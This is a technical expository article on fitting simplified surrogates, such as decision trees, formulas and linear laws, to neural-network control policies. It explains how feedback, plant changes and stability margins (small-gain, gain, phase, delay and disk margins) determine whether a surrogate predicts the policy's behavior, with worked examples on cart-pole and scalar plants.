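# When a simplified surrogate of a control policy predicts its behavior under feedback and shift

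## What is a surrogate of a control policy, and what should it predict?

A control policy is a rule that turns observations of a machine into actions on it. A thermostat follows a very short rule, such as turning the heater on below 19 degrees, while an airliner's autopilot follows a long one. Control engineers tend to say *controller* where machine-learning researchers say *policy*, and they call the system being controlled the *plant*. Many recent policies are neural networks. In reinforcement learning, a training program repeatedly lets the network run the plant, scores what happens, and adjusts the network's weights to raise the score. The trained network may control the plant very well, but it often has thousands of weights, and nobody can tell from looking at them what the machine will do next.

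A *surrogate* is a simpler policy that stands in for a neural network control policy. It can be a decision tree, a formula, a linear law, or sometimes a much smaller network. People usually build one by recording what the network did in many situations and fitting the simpler policy to that record. The fit can be very close. It is a separate and harder question whether the fit stays close once the surrogate's own actions determine the next situation, or once the machine or its surroundings change.

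### A cart, a pole and a loop

The cart-pole is the standard test problem for control policies. *MoËT* (2019), a paper on turning networks into trees, describes a common version. A rigid pole is hinged to a cart that rolls along a track, and the policy pushes the cart left or right at every time step. The *state* consists of the cart's position x and velocity v and the pole's angle θ and angular velocity ω. A run ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the center, or after 200 steps.

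Write s for the state, a for the action, f for the plant and π for the policy. Then

a(t) = π(s(t))  and  s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t)).

Substituting the first into the second gives the *closed loop*, s(t+1) = f(s(t), π(s(t))), in which each action helps produce the next state and so the next action. The policy π is a function from states to actions and does not contain f, so it would be the same function if the pole were twice as long. The cart's motion depends on both π and f.

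### Why people want one, and what it looks like

Dhebar, Deb and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees*, give three reasons for wanting a readable policy: it shows how the control works, it runs on modest hardware, and it may be easier to extend to a more complex version of the problem. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, want one so that they can prove properties of the controller. A decision tree divides the state space into regions, each with one simple rule, so if the plant is piecewise linear, the closed loop is too. Standard solvers can then search the closed loop for a state that leads to failure. The same search with a neural network is slow and often infeasible.

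Sometimes people build a surrogate only for speed. In *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers* (2026), the original policy is a program rather than a network. It solves an optimization problem at every step, which takes about 193 milliseconds, while its surrogate takes about 0.06 milliseconds.

An invented but typical tree for the cart pushes right if the pole leans right by more than 2 degrees, pushes left if it leans left by more than 2 degrees, and otherwise pushes toward the side the pole is turning to. Trees extracted from real networks vary widely in size. Bastani and colleagues extracted one with a single test and two leaves for the cart-pole, and one with 9,757 nodes for the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot.

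A formula looks quite different. Dhebar and colleagues extracted one from a trained cart-pole network. Rescale the cart's position, the pole's angle and the pole's angular velocity so that each goes from 1 (the left end of a set range) to 2 (the right end), and call the results p, q and w. The rule is to push left whenever

2.39 ≤ p/q² + 3.50/w² ≤ 5.06

and to push right otherwise. A reader can get things out of this line that nobody could get out of the weights. The cart's velocity is missing, for a start, so the rule pushes the same way whether the cart is racing along or standing still. With the pole leaning right and turning right (q = w = 2), the middle term is at most 1.375 and the rule pushes right, as it should. For the opposite corner (q = w = 1) Dhebar and colleagues conclude that the rule always pushes left. The arithmetic is a bit less tidy than that. The middle term there is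 p + 3.5, which passes 5.06 once p exceeds 1.56, so with the cart well over to the right the rule pushes right under a pole that is falling left. Maybe the network does the same in that corner, or maybe the fit went wrong there. Reading the formula won't settle it; only a comparison with the network will.

The linear law, the oldest of the three, sets force = k₁x + k₂v + k₃θ + k₄ω, with four fixed coefficients. If the cart accepts only left and right, the law uses just the sign of that sum. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026), a master's seminar project, gives its tree the input θ + Kω, the pole's angle plus a multiple of its rate of change. That quantity multiplied by a gain is a proportional-derivative controller, a textbook design. With more than two actions, a linear policy computes one weighted sum per action and takes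 the action with the largest sum. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) prints such a policy for an underpowered car that must rock its way out of a valley. The whole policy is three short sums and two comparisons.

"Simple" is ambiguous, as Kohler and colleagues point out. It can mean that a single action is easy to work out by hand or that the entire policy is easy to read. In a big decision tree, a single action is quick to work out because only one path matters for any one state, but reading the whole tree is tedious.

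### Action, trajectory, outcome

A surrogate should at least predict the action the original policy will take in a given state. When the actions come from a short list, the natural score is the share of states in which the two policies choose the same action. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026), which extracts rules from the networks of simulated creatures, defines accuracy this way. When the action is continuous, such as a force, the score is the average or largest distance between their actions. *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability* (2021) finds the largest distance more relevant to stability, but warns that even a small value on test data is not enough for control design.

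Even at this level, an evaluator must choose which states to count and which actions to treat as the same. In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) lay an even grid over the state space where they can, which gives weight to states the network may never reach. Scoring on the network's own recordings gives weight only to states it did reach. In *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) study a pendulum with 100 numbered actions. The force depends on the sine of the chosen value over two full periods, so several action numbers produce nearly the same push. A surrogate could choose a different number from the network at almost every step and still move the cart almost identically.

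Second, a surrogate should predict the trajectory, such as where the cart and pole will be at each step of the next ten seconds. We can test this by letting the original policy and the surrogate each control the plant from the same starting state, then comparing the paths. Both runs need the same disturbances, because otherwise the paths could differ by chance as well as because of the policies. *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers* gives both controllers an identical sequence of measurement noise for this reason.

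The third thing a surrogate might predict is the outcome of a run, such as whether the pole stays up, whether the cart hits the end of the track, or how much energy the run uses or reward it loses. An outcome reduces a trajectory to a verdict or a number, so someone has to specify which one. Bastani and colleagues note that a perfect cart-pole score requires only that the pole never drop below a certain height. Stability, in their sense, requires the state to settle at its target from every start in some region around it. A pole that rocks forever between 5 degrees left and 5 degrees right gets a perfect score but is not stable in this sense.

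Dahlin and colleagues use a finer measure of outcome. They run each policy from many points across the state space, add up the reward from each run, and take the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of totals. They choose this measure because it reflects where the policy takes the plant, which a count of matching actions does not. The measure still doesn't distinguish between different motions that earn the same total.

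If a surrogate matched the network's action in *every* state, it would also produce the same trajectory and outcome. Real surrogates match in most states, or nearly match, which guarantees very little about the trajectory or outcome. Nor do mismatched actions always lead to a different outcome. Dispoto and colleagues give the example of a trading policy: most of the time the price hardly moves and buying or not buying gives about the same result, but occasionally a large move makes the choice decisive. A surrogate can therefore lose little despite choosing wrongly whenever the price is quiet, or lose most of the profit by choosing wrongly only at a large move. With other kinds of surrogate, too, agreement at one level doesn't guarantee agreement at another. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies when an open language model can stand in for a closed one, recommends checking a surrogate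 at the level of analysis its user has in mind.

### Two errors with the same surrogate

*Recorded-state error* is the difference between the surrogate's action and the network's action on states that the network visited, usually averaged over a recording. The network controls the plant, and the surrogate only computes what it would do in the same states. *Rollout error* is the difference between two trajectories, one with the network controlling the plant and one with the surrogate controlling it. Al-Tamari and Kadour report both comparisons for their pendulum. One plot compares the tree's force with the network's on the same recorded states, and another shows the two forces over time from separate runs.

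Engineers in *system identification*, who build models of physical systems from data, have long made a similar distinction. *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) separates *one-step-ahead* prediction, where the model gets fresh measurements before every step, from *free-run* or simulated output, where the model gets its own earlier outputs instead. Schoukens and Ljung (2019) illustrate the difference in *Nonlinear System Identification*. In their example, the true system is y(t) = y(t−1) + u(t) + C, and the model omits the constant C. The model's one-step-ahead error is always C, but its free-run error after t steps is C·t. If C = 0.01, the free-run error reaches 5 after 500 steps.

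The analogy is good but not perfect. A policy's output goes into the plant, and what comes back is a state to which the policy can respond, so feedback may shrink an error as well as pile it up. Take a plant with a single number for its state, x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t), which doubles any deviation if left alone. Let the original policy be u = −1.5x. The closed loop is then x(t+1) = 0.5x(t), and a start at 1 dies away quickly. Record 50 steps of this and compare two surrogates:

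| Surrogate | Mean recorded-state error | Closed loop when it runs the plant | Distance from the original's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = −1.5x + 0.024 | 0.024 | x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.024 | settles at 0.048 |
| u = −0.9x | 0.024 | x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) | about 117 after 50 steps, and growing |

Both surrogates fit the recording equally well. The second surrogate's error is proportional to x, and the original policy drives x to zero almost at once, so the error is too small to notice in nearly all the recorded states. A recording with more states away from zero would have revealed the error early on. How large an error a feedback loop can tolerate depends on its stability margins.

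### Predicting the network versus doing its job

*Fidelity* is how well the surrogate predicts what the network does. *Performance* is how well a policy does the task. Papers on extracted policies often report performance because it is easy to measure and matters to users, but Dahlin and colleagues object that performance alone doesn't show how well a surrogate matches or explains the network. Fidelity applies at all three levels: the network's actions, its trajectories and its failures.

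The difference between a good replacement for a network and a good prediction of it is clearest when the surrogate is the better policy. Dhebar and colleagues first fit a tree of formulas to the network's recorded actions. They can then keep the shape of the tree and retune its coefficients to maximize the average reward over 20 runs, without using the network. In a task where one car follows another, the retuned tree kept to the desired gap of 30 meters more closely than the network did. That makes it a better replacement, but anyone who used it to predict how well the network keeps the gap would be too optimistic.

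Dispoto and colleagues look for the linear policy most similar to the original rather than the best one, although their training objective also rewards good actions. By contrast, *BASIL* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar, 2025) evolves short lists of if-then rules by trying them directly on the cart-pole and similar tasks. Those rules are readable policies, but they aren't surrogates because there is no original policy for them to be faithful to.

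### A model of the policy or a model of the loop

One could also fit a simple model of the whole closed loop, rather than of π, to the same recordings. This model would map the current state directly to the next one, without computing an action. It may be enough for forecasting an unchanged machine under an unchanged policy.

A model of the whole loop may not be enough to predict what happens when part of the loop changes. The loop x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) could come from the plant 2x + u with the policy −1.5x, or from the plant x + u with the policy −0.5x. Suppose the motor weakens and delivers half the intended action. The first loop becomes 1.25x(t) and grows without bound, while the second becomes 0.75x(t) and still converges to zero. The original model, 0.5x(t), was correct for both loops, so we can't use it to tell which outcome will occur. We can connect a surrogate of the policy alone to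 a new plant, or to a simulation of one, and predict how the loop will behave there.

*Time-series Foundation Models for Predictive Control* (2026) examines this problem in heated buildings, where a controller sets the supply temperature based on the observed state. A model can forecast such data accurately and still mispredict the effect of changing the supply temperature, because forecasting requires predicting only what happens under the usual policy, while control requires predicting what would happen under other actions. The paper tests for this by simulating the same building under several future controls, with the same weather and starting state, and checking whether the model's predictions differ from one another as much as the true outcomes do. *Hierarchical Decomposition of Nonlinear Dynamics and Control* (2020) models the plant's dynamics and the policy separately, using models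 that switch between a few simple regimes for both.

### Two kinds of change, and one that comes for free

An *input shift* is a change in which states or observations occur while the plant stays the same. If the cart starts near the end of its track, or the pole starts at 10 degrees instead of 1, the policy receives inputs that were rare in the recording. A *dynamics shift* is a change in f, such as a longer pole, a sticky wheel or a weakened motor. Neither shift changes the network's function π. But a dynamics shift nearly always also changes which states occur, and the surrogate may fit poorly in the new ones.

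Feedback alone can shift the inputs. The surrogate pushes the cart slightly differently from the network, so the cart ends up in a slightly different place, and the next input is one the network might never have received. Machine-learning researchers call this *covariate shift*, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how it can compound, as unfamiliar states cause worse actions, which lead to even less familiar states.

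*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways a past action can affect a policy's next input. The action can change the state of the plant, as with the cart, or the policy can receive its own previous action directly as an input. The paper's example is a car that learns from recordings of a human driver. In the recordings, the previous action predicts the current one almost perfectly, because people who are braking usually keep braking, so the learned rule relies on the previous action. The rule performs very well on recorded data, but when it brakes once by mistake on the road, "braking" becomes its next input and it keeps braking.

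None of this applies to a surrogate that only receives the network's observations while the network controls the machine. The states still result from the network's own actions, so on an unchanged machine in familiar conditions, the surrogate's error on recorded states is a fair guide to how well it will predict the network's next action. The shift arises when the surrogate takes control, even in simulation, which it must do to predict a trajectory or an outcome.

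## How much surrogate error can a feedback loop tolerate?

Suppose the trained policy for the doubling plant x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) is u = −1.05x. The closed loop is then x(t+1) = 0.95x(t), so any deviation from zero shrinks by 5 percent per step. If a surrogate fitted to this policy is u = −0.98x, the loop with the surrogate in control is x(t+1) = 1.02x(t), and the deviation grows by 2 percent per step.

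This surrogate does well on the usual scores. Its *gain*, the number that multiplies the state, is 6.7 percent too small (0.98 instead of 1.05). The action error is 0.07x in every state, and (0.07/1.05)² is about 0.0044, so the surrogate explains 99.6 percent of the squared action. But when both loops start at x = 1, the policy brings the state down to 0.006 after 100 steps, while the surrogate lets it grow to 7.2. Better data would not have revealed this failure, because the surrogate gets the same score however widely the recorded states are spread.

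The effect of a 0.07 error depends on how far the policy's loop factor is below 1, the point where deviations stop shrinking. A loop factor of 0.95 is only 0.05 below it. If the policy had instead been u = −1.5x and the surrogate u = −1.43x, the loop factor would have gone from 0.5 to 0.57, and both states would have been below 0.004 after ten steps.

### The small-gain condition

We can work out the tolerable error without running the surrogate at all. Write the surrogate as the policy plus an error, π(x) + e(x), and put it into the plant:

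x(t+1) = 2x(t) − 1.05x(t) + e(x(t)) = 0.95x(t) + e(x(t)).

So the surrogate's loop is the policy's loop with the surrogate's error added to the action. Fabiani and Goulart (2021) start by rewriting the loop the same way in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, where they ask whether a neural network can safely replace a slower controller.

Next, forget for a moment where the extra action comes from and call it a disturbance d(t). Unrolling the loop gives

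x(t) = 0.95ᵗx(0) + d(t−1) + 0.95d(t−2) + 0.95²d(t−3) + …

If no disturbance is larger than D, the disturbance terms add up to at most D(1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …) = D/(1 − 0.95) = 20D. The factor of 20 is the gain from an action disturbance to the state with the original policy in the loop. For the policy u = −1.5x, the gain is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2.

Now remember that the disturbance is really the surrogate's error, which depends on the state. Suppose the error is never more than ε times the size of the state. Let M be the largest value of |x| up to some time. Then no disturbance up to that time exceeds εM, and so

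M ≤ |x(0)| + 20εM.

If 20ε is below 1, this rearranges to M ≤ |x(0)|/(1 − 20ε). With ε = 0.03, for example, the state never exceeds 2.5 times its starting value. The bound is the same for every time, so the state cannot grow without limit. In this one-dimensional loop, the state also shrinks to zero, because |x(t+1)| ≤ (0.95 + ε)|x(t)|. If 20ε is 1 or more, the inequality puts no limit on M.

The *small-gain condition* requires the gain from an action disturbance to the state, multiplied by the surrogate's error gain ε, to be below 1. An error in the action passes through the plant and changes the state, which causes a new error. If the product is below 1, each new error is smaller than the last. For the policy u = −1.05x, the product is 20ε, so the condition certifies every surrogate with ε below 0.05.

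The surrogate u = −0.98x has an error gain of 0.07, so it fails the test (20 × 0.07 = 1.4), and it is unstable. The surrogate u = −1.12x has the same error gain and also fails, but it is stable, with a loop factor of 0.88. The condition is therefore sufficient for stability but not necessary. Any law u = −kx with k between 1 and 3 stabilizes this plant, but only those with k between 1.00 and 1.10 satisfy the condition.

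The bound is so cautious on one side because it ignores the sign of the error. In exchange, it covers more than errors that are a fixed multiple of x. The error could be curved, change over time or depend on old observations, and the bound would still hold. For that whole class of errors, 0.05 is the exact limit, since e(x) = 0.05x already brings the loop factor to 1. Fabiani and Goulart defend their own conditions similarly. They say that a network that fails the conditions may still work well in practice, but that an adversary could choose an error barely above the size limit and stop the state from converging.

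The condition depends on the largest ratio of error to state, |e(x)|/|x|, so the average error over recorded states is the wrong measure. The earlier surrogate u = −0.9x, fitted to the policy u = −1.5x, had a tiny mean error, but its error ratio is 0.6 in every state. This exceeds the limit of 0.5 set by the policy's disturbance gain of 2.

For plants with many states, and controllers with memory, the same condition holds with frequency responses in place of single numbers. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *On Controller Reduction in Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control with Performance Bounds*, write G for the plant, K for the original controller and Δ for the difference between the simplified controller and K. In the classical version, the simplified controller stabilizes the plant if the peak over all frequencies of

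(I − GK)⁻¹GΔ

is below 1, and if both controllers have the same number of unstable modes of their own and none on the borderline. Ren and colleagues drop the matching of unstable modes. They require two products of this kind to have peaks below 1, and Δ(I − GK)⁻¹ to be stable. Their proof rests on one identity. Write X = (I − GK)⁻¹G and Y = (I − GK)⁻¹, both of which are stable because K stabilizes the plant. Then (I − G(K + Δ))⁻¹ = (I − XΔ)⁻¹Y. The only new factor is (I − XΔ)⁻¹, and the small-gain theorem guarantees that it is stable.

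They work in continuous time, but the same algebra applies in discrete time. For the doubling plant, X is 1/(z − 0.95), where z moves around the unit circle as the frequency rises. The magnitude of X is 20 at z = 1, which corresponds to a constant disturbance, and 0.51 at z = −1, which corresponds to a disturbance that flips sign at every step. The loop therefore amplifies a steady error about 39 times as much as an alternating one, which is why many controller-reduction methods weight the error by frequency.

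### Errors that grow with the state and errors that don't

The errors considered so far are proportional to the state, which makes them dangerous because a larger state produces a larger error, which in turn makes the state larger. An error that never exceeds a fixed size c cannot grow this way. The difference δ between the surrogate's path and the policy's path then follows δ(t+1) = 0.95δ(t) + e, where e is the error at that step, and by the sum above it never exceeds 20c. For example, the surrogate u = −1.05x + 0.01 settles at 0.2 rather than 0. This is the worst case for an error of size 0.01, because the error always pushes in the same direction. An error that alternates between +0.01 and −0.01 moves the state by only about 0.005.

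Decision trees make errors of this bounded kind, at least over the range they cover. Suppose a tree divides the line into leaves 0.02 wide and, in each leaf, takes the action the policy would take at the midpoint. Its error is at most 1.05 × 0.01 = 0.0105, so the state ends up within 0.21 of zero. But the state almost never settles. The action is constant inside a leaf, so the plant doubles the distance between two states at every step while they share a leaf. In the leaf around zero the action is zero, which makes the error ratio there 1.05, or 21 times the small-gain limit. Someone using this tree would be right to predict that the state will stay near zero, but would probably be wrong about its exact position 50 steps ahead.

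Fabiani and Goulart's main theorem covers both kinds of error. Their original policy is *model predictive control* (MPC), which solves an optimization problem at every step, and their surrogate is a network made of linear pieces. If the worst-case error is below a certain threshold, the state converges to some neighborhood of the target. If, near the target, the error also changes slowly enough from one state to the next, the state converges to the target itself. The tree above could meet the size requirement but not the one on slow change. Fabiani and Goulart also provide a tuning parameter that allows a larger error in exchange for a slower guaranteed rate of convergence.

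Applying these results requires the worst-case error over all relevant states, but a recording contains only some of them. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) fills the gaps with Lipschitz constants, which cap how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. A decision tree has no such constant because its output jumps at splits. If two policies nearly agree at a recorded state and neither can change quickly, they also nearly agree at nearby states. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) computes the worst case exactly. A network with ReLU activations, a linear law, and MPC for a linear plant all consist of linear pieces, so a solver can search the pieces for the state where two policies disagree most. The paper proposes keeping that error within the disturbances that robust MPC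 is designed to tolerate. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) also starts from robust MPC and transfers its safety and stability guarantees to a network with a certified error bound.

In Schwan and colleagues' framework, engineers already know that the original policy is stable, but they usually don't know this about a trained network when they start building a surrogate for it. Until they find the disturbance gain of the loop between the original network and the plant, they have no limit to compare the surrogate's error with.

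Even a bounded error can destabilize a loop if the actuator has limits. Suppose the action in the doubling plant must stay between −1 and 1. Once the state exceeds 1, no allowed action can bring it back, because even the strongest push leaves the next state farther out (2x − 1 > x). The policy u = −1.05x, cut off at ±1, still recovers from every starting state between −1 and 1. With a constant error of 0.04 added to its action, the state settles at 0.8. With an error of 0.06, the state moves toward 1.2, crosses 1, and never returns. The factor of 20 from the linear loop applies only while the action stays within its limits.

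### Gain, phase and delay margins

Long before anyone fitted surrogates to networks, engineers measured how much error a feedback loop could tolerate, because the real plant never quite matches the model used in design. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) multiplies the loop by a factor f, which is 1 for the nominal design, and examines how far f can move before the loop becomes unstable. In a single loop, f has the same effect on stability whether it comes from the plant or the policy. A surrogate that always gives 93 percent of the network's action therefore affects stability in the same way as a motor that delivers 93 percent of what the network commands.

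The *gain margin* is the range of positive values f can take without making the loop unstable. For the policy u = −1.05x on the doubling plant, that range is 0.952 to 2.857, because 1.05f must lie between 1 and 3. The surrogate u = −0.98x corresponds to f = 0.933, which is just outside the range. Engineers often give these factors in decibels, 20log₁₀(f), so a factor of 2 is about 6 dB.

Surrogate error and changes in the plant use up the same stability margin, so a surrogate that is harmless now can fail after the plant changes. For the policy u = −1.5x, the lower limit is 0.667. If the motor weakens to 68 percent of its strength, the policy still works, with a loop factor of 0.98. The surrogate u = −1.43x, which was harmless at full strength, is now unstable, with a loop factor of about 1.03.

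A loop responds to an oscillation with another of the same frequency. The *phase margin* is the largest extra lag, in degrees of a cycle, that the loop can take at any frequency without becoming unstable. The *delay margin* is the same kind of tolerance measured in time, and tells us how late the action can arrive.

| | u = −1.05x | u = −1.5x |
|---|---|---|
| Loop factor | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Gain from action disturbance to state | 20 | 2 |
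| Error gain certified by small gain | below 0.05 | below 0.5 |
| Gain margin | 0.952 to 2.857 | 0.667 to 2 |
| Phase margin | 12.4° | 29.0° |
| Action arrives one step late | unstable, grows about 2.5% per step | unstable, grows about 22% per step |

Both policies fail if the action arrives one full step late, but the one that tolerates a weaker motor fails much faster, so we can't rank their robustness with a single number.

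Delay is an easy error to miss in a surrogate. Suppose the fitting program uses the previous observation instead of the current one and returns u(t) = −1.05x(t−1). While the original policy controls the plant, each state is 0.95 times the one before, so the surrogate's action is only 5.3 percent too strong. It explains 99.7 percent of the squared action, a better score than that of u = −0.98x. But when the surrogate controls the plant, it produces a growing oscillation. A surrogate that averages its last few observations to smooth out noise also adds a delay, though usually a smaller one.

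A learned policy can have almost no stability margin. In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) studied a textbook control problem in which the policy sees only a noisy measurement of the state. Control theorists had known for decades that the optimal controller for this problem is fragile. Venkataraman and Seiler searched for a policy by gradient ascent from 30,000 random starts. The best policy they found had four parameters and a cost only 8.3 percent above the optimum, but its gain margin ran from 0.9633 to 1.0109 and its phase margin was a third of a degree. A surrogate that reproduced this policy with every action 1.1 percent too strong would explain 99.99 percent of the squared action and make the loop unstable. A good score on the task does not imply a wider margin, since the optimal controller's gain margin was even narrower,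 from 0.9802 to 1.0007.

Their remedy is to randomly perturb the plant's input during training, which trades some performance for margin. A network trained that way should be easier to replace with a surrogate, because its loop tolerates more error.

### The disk margin

A surrogate usually has errors in both gain and phase, and a loop that tolerates either error alone can become unstable under a small combination of the two. Seiler and colleagues give the example of a third-order plant with a constant controller. The gain alone can rise by a factor of 3.6, or the phase alone can lag by 29.1 degrees, before the loop becomes unstable. From the combination they compute, a gain only 23 percent too high and a lag of 23 degrees together destabilize the loop.

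They also construct a more extreme loop with a respectable phase margin of 45 degrees and a respectable gain margin from 0.2 to 2.1, which a small simultaneous change in gain and phase can destabilize. They write that hand-designed controllers rarely had this problem because such controllers had too few adjustable parameters. An automatic search over a rich class of controllers, such as training a neural network, may improve both margins while making the loop more fragile to combined changes.

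The *disk margin* covers simultaneous changes in gain and phase. One complex number can represent both, so the allowed values of f form a region around 1 in the complex plane. In the simplest version the region is a disk, f = 1 + δ with |δ| below α, and the disk margin is the largest α for which the loop is stable for every f in the disk. Seiler and colleagues show that this α is 1/‖T‖, where T = L/(1 + L), L is the response once around the loop, and ‖T‖ is the peak size of T over all frequencies. For the policy u = −1.05x the peak is 21, which gives α = 0.048. This equals the small-gain limit of 0.05 divided by the policy's gain of 1.05. A surrogate whose *relative* error stays below 4.8 percent at every frequency is therefore safe on this plant. For u = −1.5x the limit is 33 percent. Other versions use an off-center disk, for instance so that the gain may rise or fall by the same factor.

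For machines with several actuators, NASA's *Multi-loop Disk Margins* (2025), a workshop lecture, recommends varying all channels at once when computing margins. It warns that the easier method, varying one channel while holding the others at their nominal values, can be overly optimistic. A surrogate normally gets every channel slightly wrong at the same time, so one-at-a-time margins are a poor guide to how much surrogate error the loop can tolerate.

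Some control designs have guaranteed stability margins. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) uses the *linear quadratic regulator*, a linear law that minimizes a weighted sum of squared states and actions when the whole state is available. In continuous time, the loop is guaranteed to stay stable if the gain in any single input channel halves or grows without limit, or if the phase in that channel shifts by up to 60 degrees. Neural networks have no comparable built-in guarantee, so their margins have to be measured.

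### Finding the margins of a neural policy

A network with a single neuron is enough to compare the three usual methods. Let the policy on the doubling plant be u = −1.5tanh(x). Near zero, tanh(x) is almost equal to x, so the policy acts like u = −1.5x. Farther out it flattens, and the action's magnitude never exceeds 1.5. The surrogate is u = −1.43tanh(x), which is a bit under 5 percent too weak everywhere.

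**Linearization** replaces the network with its tangent at the equilibrium, the state where the machine should rest, and applies the formulas above. Like any calculation made only at the equilibrium, it cannot show how far away the state can start and still return. For this policy, the tangent is −1.5x, and the table's limit on error gain is 0.5. The surrogate's error gain is 0.07, seven times smaller. Yet when both start at x = 1.25, the network brings the state to 1.23 and eventually to zero, while under the surrogate the state rises to 1.29 and then diverges. The network recovers from any start within about 1.29 of zero, but the surrogate recovers only from within 1.19.

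The tangent can mislead even near the equilibrium. *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021) describes a learned autopilot for a small aircraft and estimates its gains from the slopes of its response curves in level flight. For the inputs that accumulate past error, the response is roughly cubic, but it slopes the opposite way in a small region around the level-flight value. The tangent is taken inside that region, so it misrepresents the rest of the curve. ReLU networks can also have a kink exactly at the equilibrium, which leaves no single tangent. For a one-dimensional plant with such a kink, *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR* (2026) computes 1 minus the size of the loop factor separately for positive and negative states and takes the smaller value as the margin. With u = −1.05x this margin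 would be 0.05, which is again the small-gain limit.

**Injection** needs no formula for the network or the plant. An experimenter multiplies the policy's output by a factor, or delays its input, and checks whether the machine still settles. Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe (2019) do this in *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* for a Furuta pendulum, which is like a cart-pole with a rotating arm instead of a cart. They reset the system near its upright position, try a delay or a factor, and find the limit by binary search, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate values. A setting passes if, in five runs, the arm stays within 8 degrees and the pendulum within 4 degrees during the fifth second. Their policy is a linear law with four coefficients, but the procedure would be the same for a network.

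The margins they measured did help predict failure on the real pendulum. They trained controllers in simulation and then tested them on the hardware. Controllers trained for reward alone let the pendulum fall in 80 percent of runs, those trained for reward and delay margin in 32 percent, and those trained for reward and lower gain margin in none. With 2 extra grams on the pendulum, the failure rates were 100, 84 and 0 percent. They tested only five controllers of each kind, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

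Injection can miss a slow instability if the run is too short. Turchetta and colleagues had to discard some controllers that looked stable until they ran longer simulations. The surrogate u = −0.98x would also look stable in a short run. A state that starts at 0.01 reaches only 0.07 after 100 steps, so the surrogate would pass a test of that length that allows deviations up to 0.1.

Shin, He and Tsourdos (2019), in *A Domain-Knowledge-Aided Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Flight Control Design*, apply injection to an actual neural policy, a network that sets the gains of a conventional autopilot from the angle of attack, speed and height. They insert a gain just before the actuator and raise it until the simulated aircraft becomes unstable, then do the same with a time delay, which they convert to a phase. The results exceed the usual design criteria of 6 dB and 45 degrees at heights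 of 6, 8 and 10 kilometers. But they test only increases in gain. The airframe, like the doubling plant, is unstable without control, and too low a gain can also leave such plants unstable. On the doubling plant, the policy u = −1.05x would score 9.1 dB on their test, well above the 6 dB criterion, yet a surrogate 5 percent weaker would fail to stabilize the plant.

For the one-neuron network, injection near zero gives the same reassuring result as the tangent. Injection from x = 1.25 would reveal the problem, because multiplying the network's action by 0.953 gives the surrogate's action. The method can therefore detect problems far from equilibrium, but only from the starting points that someone chooses to test.

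**Matrix-inequality certificates** replace trials with a proof. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, separate the network into a linear part and its activation functions. They use only the fact that each activation's output lies between zero and its input, and they describe the disk of gain and phase errors by a similar inequality. A solver searches for an energy-like function of the state that cannot increase, whatever the activations and errors do within those limits. If it finds one, the network has that disk margin. Repeating the search with larger disks gives the largest margin the method can certify.

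Failing to find a certificate does not prove that the loop is unstable. For the one-neuron network, the method uses only the fact that tanh(x) lies between 0 and x for every state x. A policy that does nothing also fits this description and cannot stabilize the plant, so no certificate exists. The loop does diverge here from states far from equilibrium, but the method could also fail for a network that was stable everywhere if the description was too loose. Restricting the state to |x| ≤ 1 gives a tighter description. In that range tanh(x) lies between 0.76x and x, the loop factor is at most 0.86, and any surrogate with an error gain below 0.14 is safe for starts in the range. The limit computed from the tangent was 0.5. *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2025) develops similar local bounds for larger networks, for a class of plants whose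 states stay positive, and uses them to estimate the region from which the loop returns to equilibrium.

Jin and Lavaei (2018), in *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning*, certify a whole set of policies at once. They bound how steeply each action may change with each observation, and a solver checks that every policy within the bounds keeps the ratio of output energy to input energy finite. If a surrogate and the network are both within the certified bounds, we know that both loops are stable without comparing the policies, though they may still behave quite differently. The method also requires the plant's linear part to be stable on its own, so it would not apply to the doubling plant without an existing stabilizing loop.

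Most of these certificates apply to one known equilibrium. Junnarkar and colleagues leave constant offsets out of their network so that the equilibrium cannot move, but a surrogate with a small constant error does move it, as u = −1.05x + 0.01 did. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) calls analysis around a prescribed equilibrium restrictive for a similar reason, and instead bounds how far apart two trajectories of the same loop can get.

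A certificate also depends on the accuracy of the plant model behind it. Junnarkar and colleagues test their method on a cart carrying a flexible rod, but certify the margin with a simpler model in which the rod is rigid. They require a disk margin that allows the gain to change by about 3 dB or the phase by 20 degrees. Networks trained without this requirement earned a reward of about 3,000 out of a possible 4,000, the certified network earned about 2,250, and a linear controller with the same guarantee earned about 1,500. The certified network earns about a quarter less than the networks trained without the requirement, but a surrogate of it can be wrong by a known amount without making the loop unstable, at least in the rigid model.

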